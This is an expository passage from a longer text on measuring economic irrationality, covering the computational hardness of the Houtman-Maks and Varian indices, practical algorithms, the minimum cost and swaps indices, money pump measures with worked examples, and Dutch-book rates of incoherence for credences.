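| Prices at observation 1 | **1** | 0.1 | 2 |
| Prices at observation 2 | 0.1 | **1** | 0.1 |
| Prices at observation 3 | 2 | 0.1 | **1** |

If two guests have quarrelled, the agent paid 1 for each one's good when the other's cost 0.1. This gives strict arrows in both directions, so we can't keep both purchases. If they have not quarrelled, the other good was too expensive each time, so there is no arrow between them. A set of purchases is therefore coherent exactly when no two of the corresponding guests have quarrelled. Here we discard observation 2, which corresponds to leaving guest 2 at home, and get an index of 2/3. We can write down the prices quickly for any number of guests, so a fast method for computing the Houtman-Maks index would give a fast method for independent set, and therefore for every problem in NP.

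We can use the same purchases to show that Varian's index is hard to compute. Suppose we choose the levels $e_t$ to maximize their sum, and set the small price $\varepsilon$ below $1/n$. All the levels at or below $\varepsilon$ then add up to less than 1, so if the total is at least $k$, at least $k$ levels must be above $\varepsilon$. If the level for a guest's purchase is above $\varepsilon$, the purchase keeps its arrows to the goods of everyone that guest quarrelled with, so no two such guests can have quarrelled. Finding the best levels would therefore give us the size of the largest party. Cherchye and colleagues extend the proof to sums of squares and to any other fixed exponent. The CCEI avoids the difficulty because all observations share one level, which leaves few values to test.

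In the worst case, even an approximate answer is out of reach. Cherchye and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of $n^{1-\delta}$ of the best one, for any $\delta$ greater than 0. This applies to both the Houtman-Maks index and Varian's. The result rules out even weak guarantees. Keeping one purchase and discarding all the others already comes within a factor of $n$, because a single purchase is always coherent.

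Approximation is easier if we count the choices discarded instead of those kept. Boodaghians and Vetta point out that a known algorithm finds a set to discard whose size is at most on the order of $\log n \log\log n$ times the smallest possible. Both ways of counting have the same best solution, but the same error can be a much larger factor in one than in the other. If the best solution discards 2 choices out of 50, a method that discards 4 discards twice as many as necessary, but it still keeps 46 of a possible 48.

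Even for the number discarded, no fast method can guarantee a result within a factor of 1.36 of the minimum unless P equals NP. Boodaghians and Vetta also cite a proof that rules out every constant factor, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the difficulty of approximating certain puzzles. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of this conjecture, formalized in the proof checker Lean, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More*. The stronger result now assumes only that P differs from NP.

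### What the hardness results still imply

If P differs from NP, NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time method computes the index for every record. It does not show how much more time is needed, so researchers used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis is that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

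In October 2026 AI systems refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

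This matters for the Houtman-Maks index because the hypothesis implied that it takes exponential time to find the largest clique in a network of $n$ points, where a clique is a group in which every two points are connected. Swapping the connected and unconnected pairs turns an independent set into a clique, and the proof above uses one purchase per point, so the hypothesis also implied that the index takes exponential time to compute in the worst case. Because the hypothesis is false, this argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true.

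The NP-hardness results are unaffected because they do not rely on the hypothesis. P versus NP is still open, as Fortnow noted in November in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

The new algorithm also makes no practical difference for computing the index. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT solvers already use. Translating the index into 3-SAT could also add more running time than the algorithm saves. If the translation needed a variable for every pair of observations, it would have about $n^2$ variables, and the new algorithm would take longer than trying all $2^n$ subsets.

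### Computing it in practice

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the index is usually much easier to compute for real records. Several teams tested their methods on data from an experiment that Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv published in 2007, in which 93 people each made 50 choices between two assets. The experimenters had computed the index for 87 of them and given up on the other six. Such gaps can bias a study, because the search takes longest for the least coherent people.

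Dean and Martin solved the six remaining cases by treating the task as a set covering problem. First, a program lists all the cycles that contain no shorter cycle. Then it looks for the smallest set of observations that includes at least one from each of these cycles. In the running example, observation 1 belongs to every cycle that violates GARP, so discarding it alone is enough. Standard software solves set covering problems by *branch and bound*. It first allows fractions of an observation to be discarded, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the number to discard. It then uses such limits to skip most of the possible combinations.

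The hardest of the six cases took 0.12 seconds. The experimenters' method had run for more than 30 seconds on each and produced only a lower bound on the index, which could be far too low. For one participant the bound was 31 choices out of 50, but the true value was 43. Dean and Martin later reported that on simulated data their method could handle records about ten times as large as earlier methods could. Its weakness is that the list of cycles can become very long when an agent is highly incoherent.

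*Consistent Subsets* (Heufer and Hjertstrand, 2014) uses a mixed-integer programme, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, instead of listing cycles. The programme gives each observation a variable that is 1 if the choice is kept and 0 if it is discarded, and gives each bundle a utility between 0 and 1. For every choice kept, the chosen bundle must have at least as much utility as any bundle that cost no more, and strictly more than any that cost less. A further yes-or-no variable for each pair of observations allows these conditions to be written as linear inequalities. The programme maximizes the number of choices kept. It works for any number of goods and took at most 3.3 seconds per participant.

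The problem is easier when there are only two goods, because every violation then involves a contradictory pair of choices, and it is enough to discard at least one choice from each such pair. Boodaghians and Vetta show that the graph connecting these pairs is always a perfect graph, a class for which a polynomial-time algorithm exists. They also prove that the problem is already NP-complete with three goods. The proof with the dinner guests needs as many goods as observations, so this result shows that the problem is hard even with few goods.

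For two goods, Heufer and Hjertstrand adapted a simpler method published by J. Gross and D. Kaiser in 1996. It repeatedly discards the choice that contradicts the most others, with an extra rule for when two choices that contradict each other are tied. In the running example, observation 1 contradicts two others while observations 2 and 3 contradict one each, so the method discards observation 1 and stops. The method took at most 0.4 seconds per participant.

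Demetry and Hjertstrand built this method into `hmindex`, a command for the statistics program Stata. The command took at most 0.053 seconds. They found that 77 of the 93 participants could keep at least 45 of their 50 choices, 14 could keep between 40 and 44, and 2 could keep fewer than 40.

`hmindex` is fast but less reliable for records with three or more goods. It checks only pairs, so it can miss longer cycles and report too high a value. It can also, very rarely, discard more choices than necessary and report too low a value. With more than two goods, the integer programme is safer because it tests GARP itself and finds the exact maximum.

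### Adding the money back

Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, try to make the index reflect how serious the violations are. Their *minimum cost index* discards individual revealed preferences instead of whole choices. Discarding the arrow from bundle $k$ to bundle $l$ costs as much as the agent could have saved by taking $l$. The index is the cheapest way to break all the violating cycles, divided by total spending:

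$$\text{MCI} = \frac{1}{\sum_t p_t \cdot x_t} \; \min_{B} \sum_{(k \to l) \in B} p_k \cdot (x_k - x_l),$$

where $B$ is any set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle with a strict arrow. A coherent agent scores 0, and higher values are worse.

In the running example, each strict arrow costs 1 to discard and each tie costs nothing. Discarding the strict arrow from 1 to 2 and the tie from 1 to 3 is enough, since no cycle can then pass through observation 1. This costs 1 out of the 15 spent, so the index is about 6.7 percent. Ann and Bob have the same Houtman-Maks index, but this index is 10 percent for Ann and 5 percent for Bob.

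These percentages still don't measure the exploitable loss, because the index counts only the cheapest arrow needed to break a cycle, while an adversary gains on every arrow in it. Ann's cycle costs 2 to break, but an adversary could extract 5 from it. If her larger saving were 6 instead of 3, the index would be the same.

The index can also overstate the loss, because it adds up costs over arrows and one purchase can have many arrows. Suppose an agent faces four goods on four occasions and each time buys one unit of a different good for 1 when the other three cost 0.1. Each of the six pairs of purchases is contradictory, so we have to discard one arrow from each pair, at 0.9 per arrow. The total is 5.4, but the agent spent only 4, so the index is 135 percent. Treating the index as the share of its budget that an agent wasted is therefore misleading.

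In practice the index is usually small. Dean and Martin studied the packaged food and drink that 977 households in the Denver area bought over two years. The index averaged 0.16 percent of spending, and the highest value for any household was 2.68 percent. Its rank correlation was 0.91 with Afriat's index and 0.84 with the Houtman-Maks index. Dean and Martin consider it a useful compromise because those two correlated less strongly with each other, at 0.80. When they treated the purchases of 30 households as those of a single agent, the index rose to about 12 percent, so the households clearly did not have the same preferences.

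The new index is no easier to compute. Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, proves that computing it is NP-hard even for ordinary records of prices and purchases. In the proof, the agent again buys one unit of a different good each time. The good it buys now costs 2, and each other good costs 1 where there should be an arrow and 3 where there should not. Every arrow then costs exactly 1 to discard, so the cheapest solution is the one with the fewest arrows, and finding the fewest arrows that break all cycles in a graph is a known NP-hard problem. The set covering method still works if it selects arrows instead of observations and minimizes their total cost instead of their number, as Dean and Martin explain in their appendix.

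### Choices from menus without prices

The minimum cost index needs prices, so it gives up one of the main advantages of counting choices. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a way to measure how serious a violation is without them. For any ranking of the options, they count how many options on the menu rank above the one the agent chose. This is the number of options that would have to swap places with the chosen one to make the choice fit the ranking. The *swaps index* is the average number of swaps per choice under the ranking that makes this average smallest:

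$$I_S = \min_{P} \sum_{(A,a)} f(A,a) \; \big|\{x \in A : x \text{ ranks above } a \text{ in } P\}\big|,$$

where $f(A,a)$ is the share of observations in which the agent faced menu $A$ and chose $a$.

One of their examples has three options, which we can call coffee, tea and water. Suppose that an agent makes 100 choices.

| Menu | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea | Coffee | 45 |
| Tea, water | Tea | 45 |
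| Coffee, tea, water | Tea | 5 |
| Coffee, water | Water | 5 |

Any ranking with tea above coffee needs at least 45 swaps to account for the first row, and any ranking with water above tea needs at least 45 for the second. The only ranking left is coffee, tea, water. It needs one swap for each of the last ten choices, so the swaps index is 10/100, or 0.1. The Houtman-Maks index is 0.9, because we have to discard the same ten choices and can keep the other 90.

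Now suppose the agent had picked water instead of tea from the full menu. We would still have to discard ten choices, so the Houtman-Maks index would stay at 0.9. But two options rank above water, so five of the choices would need two swaps each and the swaps index would rise to 0.15. Apesteguia and Ballester consider the main advantage of their index to be that it distinguishes an agent that picks the worst of many options from one that picks the second best.

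Interpreting the number of swaps as a loss of welfare assumes that every step in the ranking matters equally. An agent that picks the worst of five excellent hotels needs four swaps and may lose almost nothing, while one that picks the worse of two treatments needs one swap and may lose a great deal. The count also depends on how finely the menu divides the options. If the menu listed five nearly identical teas instead of one, choosing water would need six swaps instead of two, although the agent would be no worse off.

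## Money pump indices: how much money can be extracted

The CCEI, Varian's index and the minimum cost index all depend on the cheapest way to make an agent's choices consistent. But an adversary can profit from every trade in a cycle where the agent overpays, not just from the cheapest link. In 2011 Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed measuring a violation by the total money an adversary could extract this way.

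### The loss from one cycle

Suppose a GARP violation runs through observations $k_1, k_2, \dots, k_m$ and back to $k_1$. At each set of prices the adversary buys the next bundle in the cycle and sells the agent the bundle it wants. By the end the adversary has bought and sold the same goods, and has made a profit of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{k_i}\cdot(x_{k_i} - x_{k_{i+1}}), \qquad \text{where } k_{m+1} = k_1.$$

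Each term is what the agent could have saved by taking the next bundle. In a GARP violation none of the terms is negative and at least one is positive. To compare agents with different budgets, Echenique and colleagues divide the profit by what the agent spent on the purchases in the cycle:

$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_i p_{k_i}\cdot(x_{k_i} - x_{k_{i+1}})}{\sum_i p_{k_i}\cdot x_{k_i}}.$$

The running example has four violating cycles. The savings come straight from its cost table.

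| Cycle | Savings | Money extracted | Spending | MPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 1 → 3 → 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 | 2 | 15 | 13.3% |
| 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 | 15 | 6.7% |

These four numbers describe one agent, and the cycles overlap. An adversary who has used the agent's first purchase in one cycle cannot use it in another, so adding the four numbers would count the same money several times.

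### Averaging over the cycles

Echenique and colleagues summarize an agent by the mean or median MPI of its violations. In the running example, the mean profit is 1.5, the mean MPI is 12.5 percent and the median MPI is 11.7 percent.

As observations are added, a record soon has too many cycles to list. A record of 26 purchases has about $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ potential cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment*, proved that computing the mean or the median is NP-hard. Researchers therefore usually consider only short cycles. Echenique and colleagues used cycles of up to four observations in their grocery study, and Chen and colleagues used only pairs. The cut-off affects the result. In the running example, the mean over the two pairs alone is 15 percent. Anyone who reports a mean MPI should therefore say which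 cycles it includes.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the mean over cycles of every length by sampling. Drawing cycles uniformly at random is impractical because it is about as hard as counting them all. Kader instead shuffles the observations and takes every pair, along with every cycle that passes through three or more consecutive observations in the shuffled order and returns to the first. This gives $(n-1)^2$ cycles per shuffle for $n$ observations, and the method keeps those that violate GARP.

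Short cycles are overrepresented in such a sample. Every shuffle contains every pair, but a particular cycle of $j \ge 3$ observations appears in only $j\,(n-j+1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders. The method corrects for this by weighting each cycle by one over the number of orders that contain it. In the running example, three of the six orders contain the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 and the other three contain its reverse, so each of these cycles gets twice the weight of a pair. The weighted average is 14.2 percent in the first three orders and 10.8 percent in the other three, and the mean of these two figures is the true mean of 12.5 percent.

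For longer records, the estimate approaches the true mean as the number of shuffles grows. On the grocery data, it differed from the short-cycle average by only 0.03 percentage points across households. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a particular cycle of six among 26 purchases appears in about one shuffle in 1.3 million, and sampling stopped after 1,200 shuffles for most households. If a household had a few contradictory pairs and many long cycles, both methods would probably miss the long ones. Kader acknowledges that such a record could require an impractical number of shuffles, but argues that violations in consumer data occur mostly in short cycles.

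Even an exact average can rise when violations disappear. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, propose measuring the adversary's total profit instead, and the running example, which comes from an earlier version of their paper, shows one reason for doing so. Suppose the agent had bought very slightly more of both goods on its third purchase. Bundle 3 would then have been too expensive at the first two observations, and only the cycle between purchases 1 and 2 would remain. Three of the four violations would be gone, but the mean profit would rise from 1.5 to 2 and the mean MPI from 12.5 to 20 percent, because the lost violations were milder than the remaining one. By the same logic, an agent could improve its score by adding mild violations to a serious one.

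### The worst cycle and the best plan

Smeulders and colleagues suggested reporting the highest and lowest MPI of any cycle, both of which a computer can find in polynomial time. The highest is easier to find than the average because joining two cycles never gives an MPI above the higher of the two. The search can therefore allow routes that repeat a purchase, and doesn't have to track which purchases each route already includes. In the running example, the highest MPI is 20 percent, with or without the small change to the third purchase.

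The cycle that yields the most money may differ from the one with the highest rate, and it is much harder to find. In the records that Shiozawa used to prove that the minimum cost index is hard to compute, the agent pays 2 each time and every arrow saves it exactly 1, so the most profitable cycle is the longest one. Finding the longest cycle in a graph is NP-hard.

A single cycle can also leave out much of the money an adversary could extract. Suppose an agent buys one unit of a different good on each of four occasions, at the following prices.

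| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | **5** | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Observation 2 | 3 | **5** | 9 | 9 |
| Observation 3 | 9 | 9 | **5** | 3 |
| Observation 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 | **5** |

The cycle between observations 1 and 2 yields 3 + 2 = 5, and the cycle between observations 3 and 4 yields 2 + 1 = 3. The two cycles have no purchase in common, so an adversary can run both and take 8. The largest cycle would still be worth 5 if the agent had made its last two purchases coherently.

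Lanier and colleagues call the adversary's profit under the best plan the *total money pump* (TMP). A plan is a reordering $\sigma$ of the observations. At the prices of observation $t$, the adversary sells the agent the bundle it wants, $x_t$, and buys the bundle $x_{\sigma(t)}$. Every bundle is bought once and sold once, so nothing is left over, and

$$\text{TMP} = \max_{\sigma} \sum_{t} p_t \cdot (x_t - x_{\sigma(t)}).$$

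There are $n!$ possible plans, but the adversary can find the best one in polynomial time by solving the assignment problem, which here means matching bundles to sets of prices at the lowest total cost. This is easier than finding the most profitable single cycle because a plan may consist of several separate cycles.

In the running example the total money pump is 2. An adversary can swap bundles 1 and 2 or use the loop 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, but either plan rules out a second cycle. The small change to the third purchase, which raised the average, leaves the total at 2.

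The total is never less than the profit from any one cycle, but as a percentage of spending it can be lower. In the example with four goods, the worst cycle has an MPI of 50 percent, because the agent lost 5 of the 10 it spent there. The total is 8 of the 20 it spent overall, or 40 percent. The maximum MPI shows how badly the agent did in the worst part of its record, while the total as a share of all spending also reflects how much of the record was affected.

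### Why the adversary's profit equals the agent's waste

Lanier and colleagues prove that an adversary's profit equals two quantities that don't involve trading. The profit is therefore a useful measure of incoherence even though most agents never meet such an adversary.

The first is forgone utility. Suppose that utility $U$ is measured in money and that the agent should maximize $U(x) - p_t \cdot x$, the worth of the goods to it minus their cost. Economists call this quasilinear utility. For a given $U$, we can work out how far the agent fell short of the maximum at each observation and add up the shortfalls. The forgone utility is the smallest total that any utility function gives:

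$$Q = \inf_U \sum_t \Big( \max_x \big[U(x) - p_t \cdot x\big] - \big[U(x_t) - p_t \cdot x_t\big] \Big).$$

The second quantity is wasted money. Let $e_U$ be the least the agent could have spent over the whole record to reach the same total utility, $\sum_t U(x_t)$, if it was free to have more at one observation and less at another. The wasted money is

$$A = \inf_U \Big( \sum_t p_t \cdot x_t - e_U \Big).$$

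The theorem states that

$$\text{TMP} = A = Q,$$

and that some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function attains both minimums. The amount an adversary could extract is therefore exactly the amount that the agent wasted according to the utility function that fits its choices best.

The quantity $A$ is closely related to Afriat's index, the CCEI. If we treat the entire record as one purchase and assume that utility adds up across observations, the share of spending that the agent wasted is $A$ divided by total spending. The CCEI measures the share wasted on the worst purchase, while the total money pump adds losses across purchases.

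**The linear program.** Roy Allen and John Rehbeck, who introduced $Q$, showed that we can compute it without searching through utility functions. It is enough to find a utility level $u_t$ and a shortfall $\varepsilon_t \ge 0$ for each observation that solve

$$\min \sum_t \varepsilon_t \quad \text{such that} \quad u_s \le u_t + p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t) + \varepsilon_t \quad \text{for all } s, t.$$

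These are Afriat's inequalities with two changes. The term $\varepsilon_t$ allows the agent to fall short of the best choice, and the worth of money $\lambda_t$, which could differ between observations in Afriat's version, is fixed at 1. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard linear programming software solves the problem quickly.

For the running example, one solution has utility levels of 4, 4 and 5 and shortfalls of 1, 1 and 0, which total 2, as the theorem requires. The corresponding utility function is the smaller of $x + 2y$ and $2x + y$, the same one we found for the CCEI. Under this function no bundle is worth more than it costs at any of the observed prices, so the agent could at best break even, and each shortfall is the amount it overpaid. Over the whole record it spent 15 to reach a total utility of 13, which it could have reached by spending 13.

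Another solution has utility levels of 4, 5 and 5 and shortfalls of 2, 0 and 0, which puts the entire loss on the first purchase. Every solution puts at least half of the loss there, because the first purchase conflicts with both of the others. So the program gives a definite total and can narrow down which choices were at fault, though it doesn't fully determine them.

**The proof.** One half of the argument shows that the adversary can never take more than the agent wasted. Take any utility function and any plan. At each observation, the best available choice is at least as good as the bundle that the adversary buys, so

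$$\max_x \big[U(x) - p_t \cdot x\big] \ge U(x_{\sigma(t)}) - p_t \cdot x_{\sigma(t)}.$$

Subtracting what the agent achieved, $U(x_t) - p_t \cdot x_t$, from both sides and summing over all observations leaves only the adversary's profit on the right, because the plan only reorders the bundles and so the utilities cancel. The forgone utility is therefore at least the profit, for any utility function and any plan. Wasted money is also at least the profit, because buying the same bundles in the adversary's order would have given the same total utility for less money, and it is at most the forgone utility.

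The other half shows that some utility function closes the gap. Consider the adversary's own purchases under the best plan. Nobody could run a money pump against them, because anyone who could do so would have found a reordering that costs even less, and the plan would not have been the best one. By an earlier theorem, purchases that admit no money pump at all fit some quasilinear utility function. According to that function, the adversary makes the best possible choice at every observation, so the inequality above becomes an equality. The agent's forgone utility is then exactly the adversary's profit. (Credences have a counterpart to this result, in which a sure loss corresponds to a distance from coherence.)

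### What the best-fitting utility function leaves open

The theorem uses the utility function under which the agent wasted the least. If the agent has a different one, it may have wasted more than any adversary could take from it, so the total money pump is a lower bound on the agent's waste.

Lanier and colleagues describe one kind of agent for which the bound is exact in the long run. It maximizes a quasilinear utility function but acts on the wrong prices, which over time follow the same distribution as the real ones. An agent that always uses last month's prices is an example. Such an agent's true utility function is among those that fit best, and in most cases a long enough record reveals it.

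They also calculate how much such an agent loses. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of a price's deviation from its average carries over to the next period, apart from random shocks, and that the agent learns prices $k$ periods late. Let $S$ be the difference between what a shopper who ignored prices would pay, on average, for the agent's mix of bundles and the least anyone could pay for it. The agent's average loss per purchase is

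$$(1 - \alpha^k)\,S.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the agent is two periods behind, it loses 19 percent of $S$. If prices were independent across periods, it would lose all of $S$, because old prices would contain no information about current ones. The same degree of inattention can therefore cause a small loss in a stable market and a large loss in a volatile one, so a larger money pump is not in itself evidence that an agent is less attentive.

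Another limitation is that the adversary's best plan requires knowing every price and purchase in advance. However, Lanier and colleagues prove that if prices and purchases follow a stable random process, this foreknowledge gives the adversary no extra advantage per purchase in the long run. The total money pump per purchase converges to what an adversary could earn by knowing only how often each set of prices and each bundle occurs.

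It also means that the loss per purchase stabilizes as a record gets longer, whereas the CCEI can only fall or stay the same. Short records still tend to understate the loss. A single purchase never shows any loss, and an adversary with two records can extract at least as much by combining them as by exploiting them separately, and may extract more. Losses are therefore not directly comparable between agents with records of very different lengths, but this matters less as the records grow.

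### Whether the adversary may lose in some rounds

The adversary's best plan may lose money in some rounds, as long as it gains more in others. The total money pump therefore tests a stronger property than GARP, called cyclical monotonicity, which holds when no reordering of the purchases would have saved the agent money overall.

The festive purchases described earlier, (1, 1) when both goods cost 1 and (2, 2) when both cost 2, satisfy GARP but not cyclical monotonicity. Their total money pump is the 2 that the opposite order would have saved, or 20 percent of spending. Afriat's inequalities show why GARP allows these choices. They require

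$$4\lambda_2 \le u_2 - u_1 \le 2\lambda_1,$$

which is possible only if money was worth at least twice as much to the agent at the first purchase as at the second. GARP permits this, but the linear program sets the worth of money to 1 throughout and records the difference as a loss. Someone who saves all year to spend freely during the holidays would have a positive total money pump without having made any choice that GARP counts as a mistake.

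In the 2024 version of their paper, Lanier and colleagues therefore also define a *constrained* total money pump. The adversary may use a plan only if

$$p_t \cdot x_{\sigma(t)} \le p_t \cdot x_t \quad \text{for every } t,$$

so that no round makes a loss. The festive purchases then yield nothing, because the adversary would make a loss in the first round. In general, the constrained pump is zero exactly when the data satisfy GARP. The equality theorem also carries over, with waste defined by comparing each purchase only with bundles that cost no more at the time. The linear program keeps only the inequalities for which observation $t$ has an arrow to observation $s$. The running example has arrows between all pairs, so both versions give 2.

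The constrained version can jump when the data change slightly, a drawback that Chen, Lanier and Quah proved every accurate index of GARP must have. For purchases 1 and 3 of the running example, both versions of the money pump give a loss of 1. After the slight change to bundle 3 that breaks their tie, the adversary would lose a little in one round and still gain 1 in the other. The unconstrained pump therefore falls only slightly below 1, while the constrained pump drops to 0. The unconstrained version never jumps, which is possible because it tests cyclical monotonicity instead of GARP and is zero only for data that satisfy cyclical monotonicity.

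The constrained version is safer unless we can assume that money was worth about the same to the agent at every observation. Echenique and colleagues make this assumption in a statistical test of their index and consider it reasonable for supermarket purchases. It is less reasonable for records that cover large changes in income, and doubtful in experiments where subjects have to spend a budget that varies from round to round. An extra token may be worth more in a round with a small budget, and subjects cannot move tokens between rounds, so the unconstrained pump could show a loss for someone who chose perfectly.

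### A perfect CCEI and a loss of 83 percent

Echenique and colleagues constructed three purchases on which their index and the CCEI disagree almost completely. The example depends on a small number $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the costs are as follows.

| | Bundle 1: (0.01, 0) | Bundle 2: (0.0099, 0.0099) | Bundle 3: (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices at observation 1: (10, 0.1) | **0.1** | 0.1 | 10 |
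| Prices at observation 2: (0.1, 10) | 0.001 | **0.1** | 0.1 |
| Prices at observation 3: (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.0198 | **1** |

The arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are ties, and there is a strict arrow from 3 back to 1, where the agent paid 1 although bundle 1 would have cost 0.01. An adversary who follows this cycle gains nothing in the first two rounds and 0.99 in the third. The agent spent 1.2 in total, so

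$$\text{MPI} = \frac{1 - \delta^2}{1 + 2\delta} = \frac{0.99}{1.2} \approx 0.83.$$

As $\delta$ shrinks, the MPI approaches 1, so an adversary could take nearly everything the agent spent. No other plan does better, so the total money pump is also 0.99. The record contains two more violations, the pair 1 and 2 with an MPI of about 0.50 and the pair 2 and 3 with an MPI of about 0.89. The mean of the three is about 0.74.

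The CCEI is still exactly 1 because every violating cycle includes at least one of the two ties, and both ties vanish at any level below 1. Varian's index gives a perfect score for the same reason. The minimum cost index does too, because discarding a tie costs nothing.

The CCEI's rating of these choices as almost coherent is defensible. If bundle 2 had been 0.1 percent larger and bundle 3 had been 0.2 percent larger, the choices would satisfy GARP and some utility function would fit them perfectly. The constrained money pump would drop to zero, while the unconstrained one would still be about 83 percent of spending. But the agent turned down bundle 3 at the second prices, when it cost only 0.0001 more than bundle 2, and then chose it at the third prices, when it cost 0.98 more. By Afriat's inequalities, a utility function can fit this only if money was worth almost 10,000 times as much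 to the agent at the second purchase as at the third. Someone who finds that believable can accept the CCEI's rating. If the agent's circumstances hardly changed between the purchases, the 83 percent describes the choices better.

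## Sure loss from incoherent degrees of belief

An adversary running a money pump can trade only the bundles that the agent bought, which limits the profit, but bets can be any size. An agent with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not loses 0.2 for sure if each bet pays 1, and 200 if each pays 1,000. Its credences are the same in both cases, so the sure loss measures incoherence only if we divide it by something that grows with the size of the bets.

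### De Finetti's betting game

In de Finetti's game, the agent announces a price $p$ for a bet that pays 1 if a certain event happens. The adversary then chooses a number $\alpha$, and the agent receives

$$\alpha\,(I - p),$$

where $I$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If $\alpha$ is positive the agent buys the bet, and if it is negative the agent sells it. The stake is the size of $\alpha$, ignoring its sign. If the adversary doubles every $\alpha$ in a Dutch book, the sure loss doubles too. The largest possible sure loss is therefore zero for a coherent agent and infinite for any other, so by itself it gives only a yes or a no.

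The game also covers conditional credences. An agent's credence in A given B is its price for a *called-off* bet on A, in which both sides get their money back if B is false. In another version, the agent announces two prices for each event, a lower one at which it will buy bets on it and an upper one at which it will sell them. This suits an agent that would pay 0.5 for a bet on rain but would not sell one for less than 0.7. Economists and statisticians call these prices lower and upper probabilities.

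### Dividing by the money at risk

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed a solution in *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998). They treat each bet as an investment by both sides, each of which has to set aside enough money, called its escrow, to cover its possible loss. If the agent pays 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, the agent can lose 0.6 and the adversary can lose 0.4, so the two escrows add up to the stake of 1.

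Dividing the sure loss by the agent's total escrow gives the *rate of loss*, and dividing it by the adversary's gives the *rate of profit*. Two other measures favour neither side and divide by the sum of all the stakes or by the largest stake. For each measure, we choose the bets that maximise the ratio. For the two credences of 0.6, the best bets have equal stakes, and a stake of 1 on each gives a sure loss of 0.2.

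| Sure loss divided by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's escrow (rate of loss) | 1.2 | 16.7% |
| Adversary's escrow (rate of profit) | 0.8 | 25% |
| Sum of the stakes | 2 | 10% |
| Largest stake | 1 | 20% |

All four numbers describe the same two credences, so a rate of incoherence means little unless we know what the researcher divided by.

The choice can also change how agents compare. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (1999), Schervish and colleagues consider three events of which exactly one will happen. One agent announces lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another announces 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets sum to 1.5, so either agent pays 1.5 for all three bets, gets 1 back and loses 0.5.

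The adversary's best plan against the first agent is to sell all three bets. It puts up 0.5 for each, or 1.5 in total, for a sure profit of 0.5, so its rate of profit is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. The same plan yields 1/3 against the second agent, but the adversary can do better by selling only the first two bets. The agent then pays 1.3 and gets back at most 1, so it loses at least 0.3. The adversary puts up 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so its rate of profit is 3/7, or about 43 percent.

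Selling the third bet as well would raise the sure loss by 0.2 but tie up another 0.8 of the adversary's money. The return on that extra money would be 25 percent, less than the 43 percent the adversary is already making. The third bet would be worth adding only if its price were above 0.3.

Both agents score the same on the other three measures, with a rate of loss of 1/3, a sum-of-stakes rate of 1/6 and a largest-stake rate of 1/2. The rate of profit differs because it depends on how cheaply an adversary can exploit the agent. This makes it useful for predicting which agents an adversary with little money would target, but less useful for judging how incoherent an agent's credences are.

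### Statistical tests at a fixed level

Schervish and colleagues wanted to use their measures to distinguish slightly incoherent statistical procedures from grossly incoherent ones. Many scientists reject a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect, when their test result would be sufficiently unlikely if the hypothesis were true. They often set the level of the test at 5 percent, meaning they accept a 5 percent chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Statisticians have long known that using the same level for every sample size is incoherent. In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* (2002), Schervish and colleagues measure how incoherent it is.

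Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, explains how a preference between tests becomes a bet. Suppose that measurements of a quantity are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 if the null hypothesis is true and 1 if the alternative is true. A scientist can make a false alarm, which is rejecting a true null hypothesis, or a miss, which is failing to reject a false one. Someone who prefers the 5 percent test to another test would rather bear the expected loss from its errors than the expected loss from the other test's errors. Swapping one expected loss for the other brings a gain if the null hypothesis is true and a loss if it is false, or the reverse, like a bet on the hypothesis.

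To see the sure loss, suppose the measurements have a standard deviation of 5 and the scientist runs one study with 25 measurements and another with 400. The table compares using the 5 percent level in both studies with using a level that varies between them.

| | 25 measurements | 400 measurements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at levels of 5% and 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
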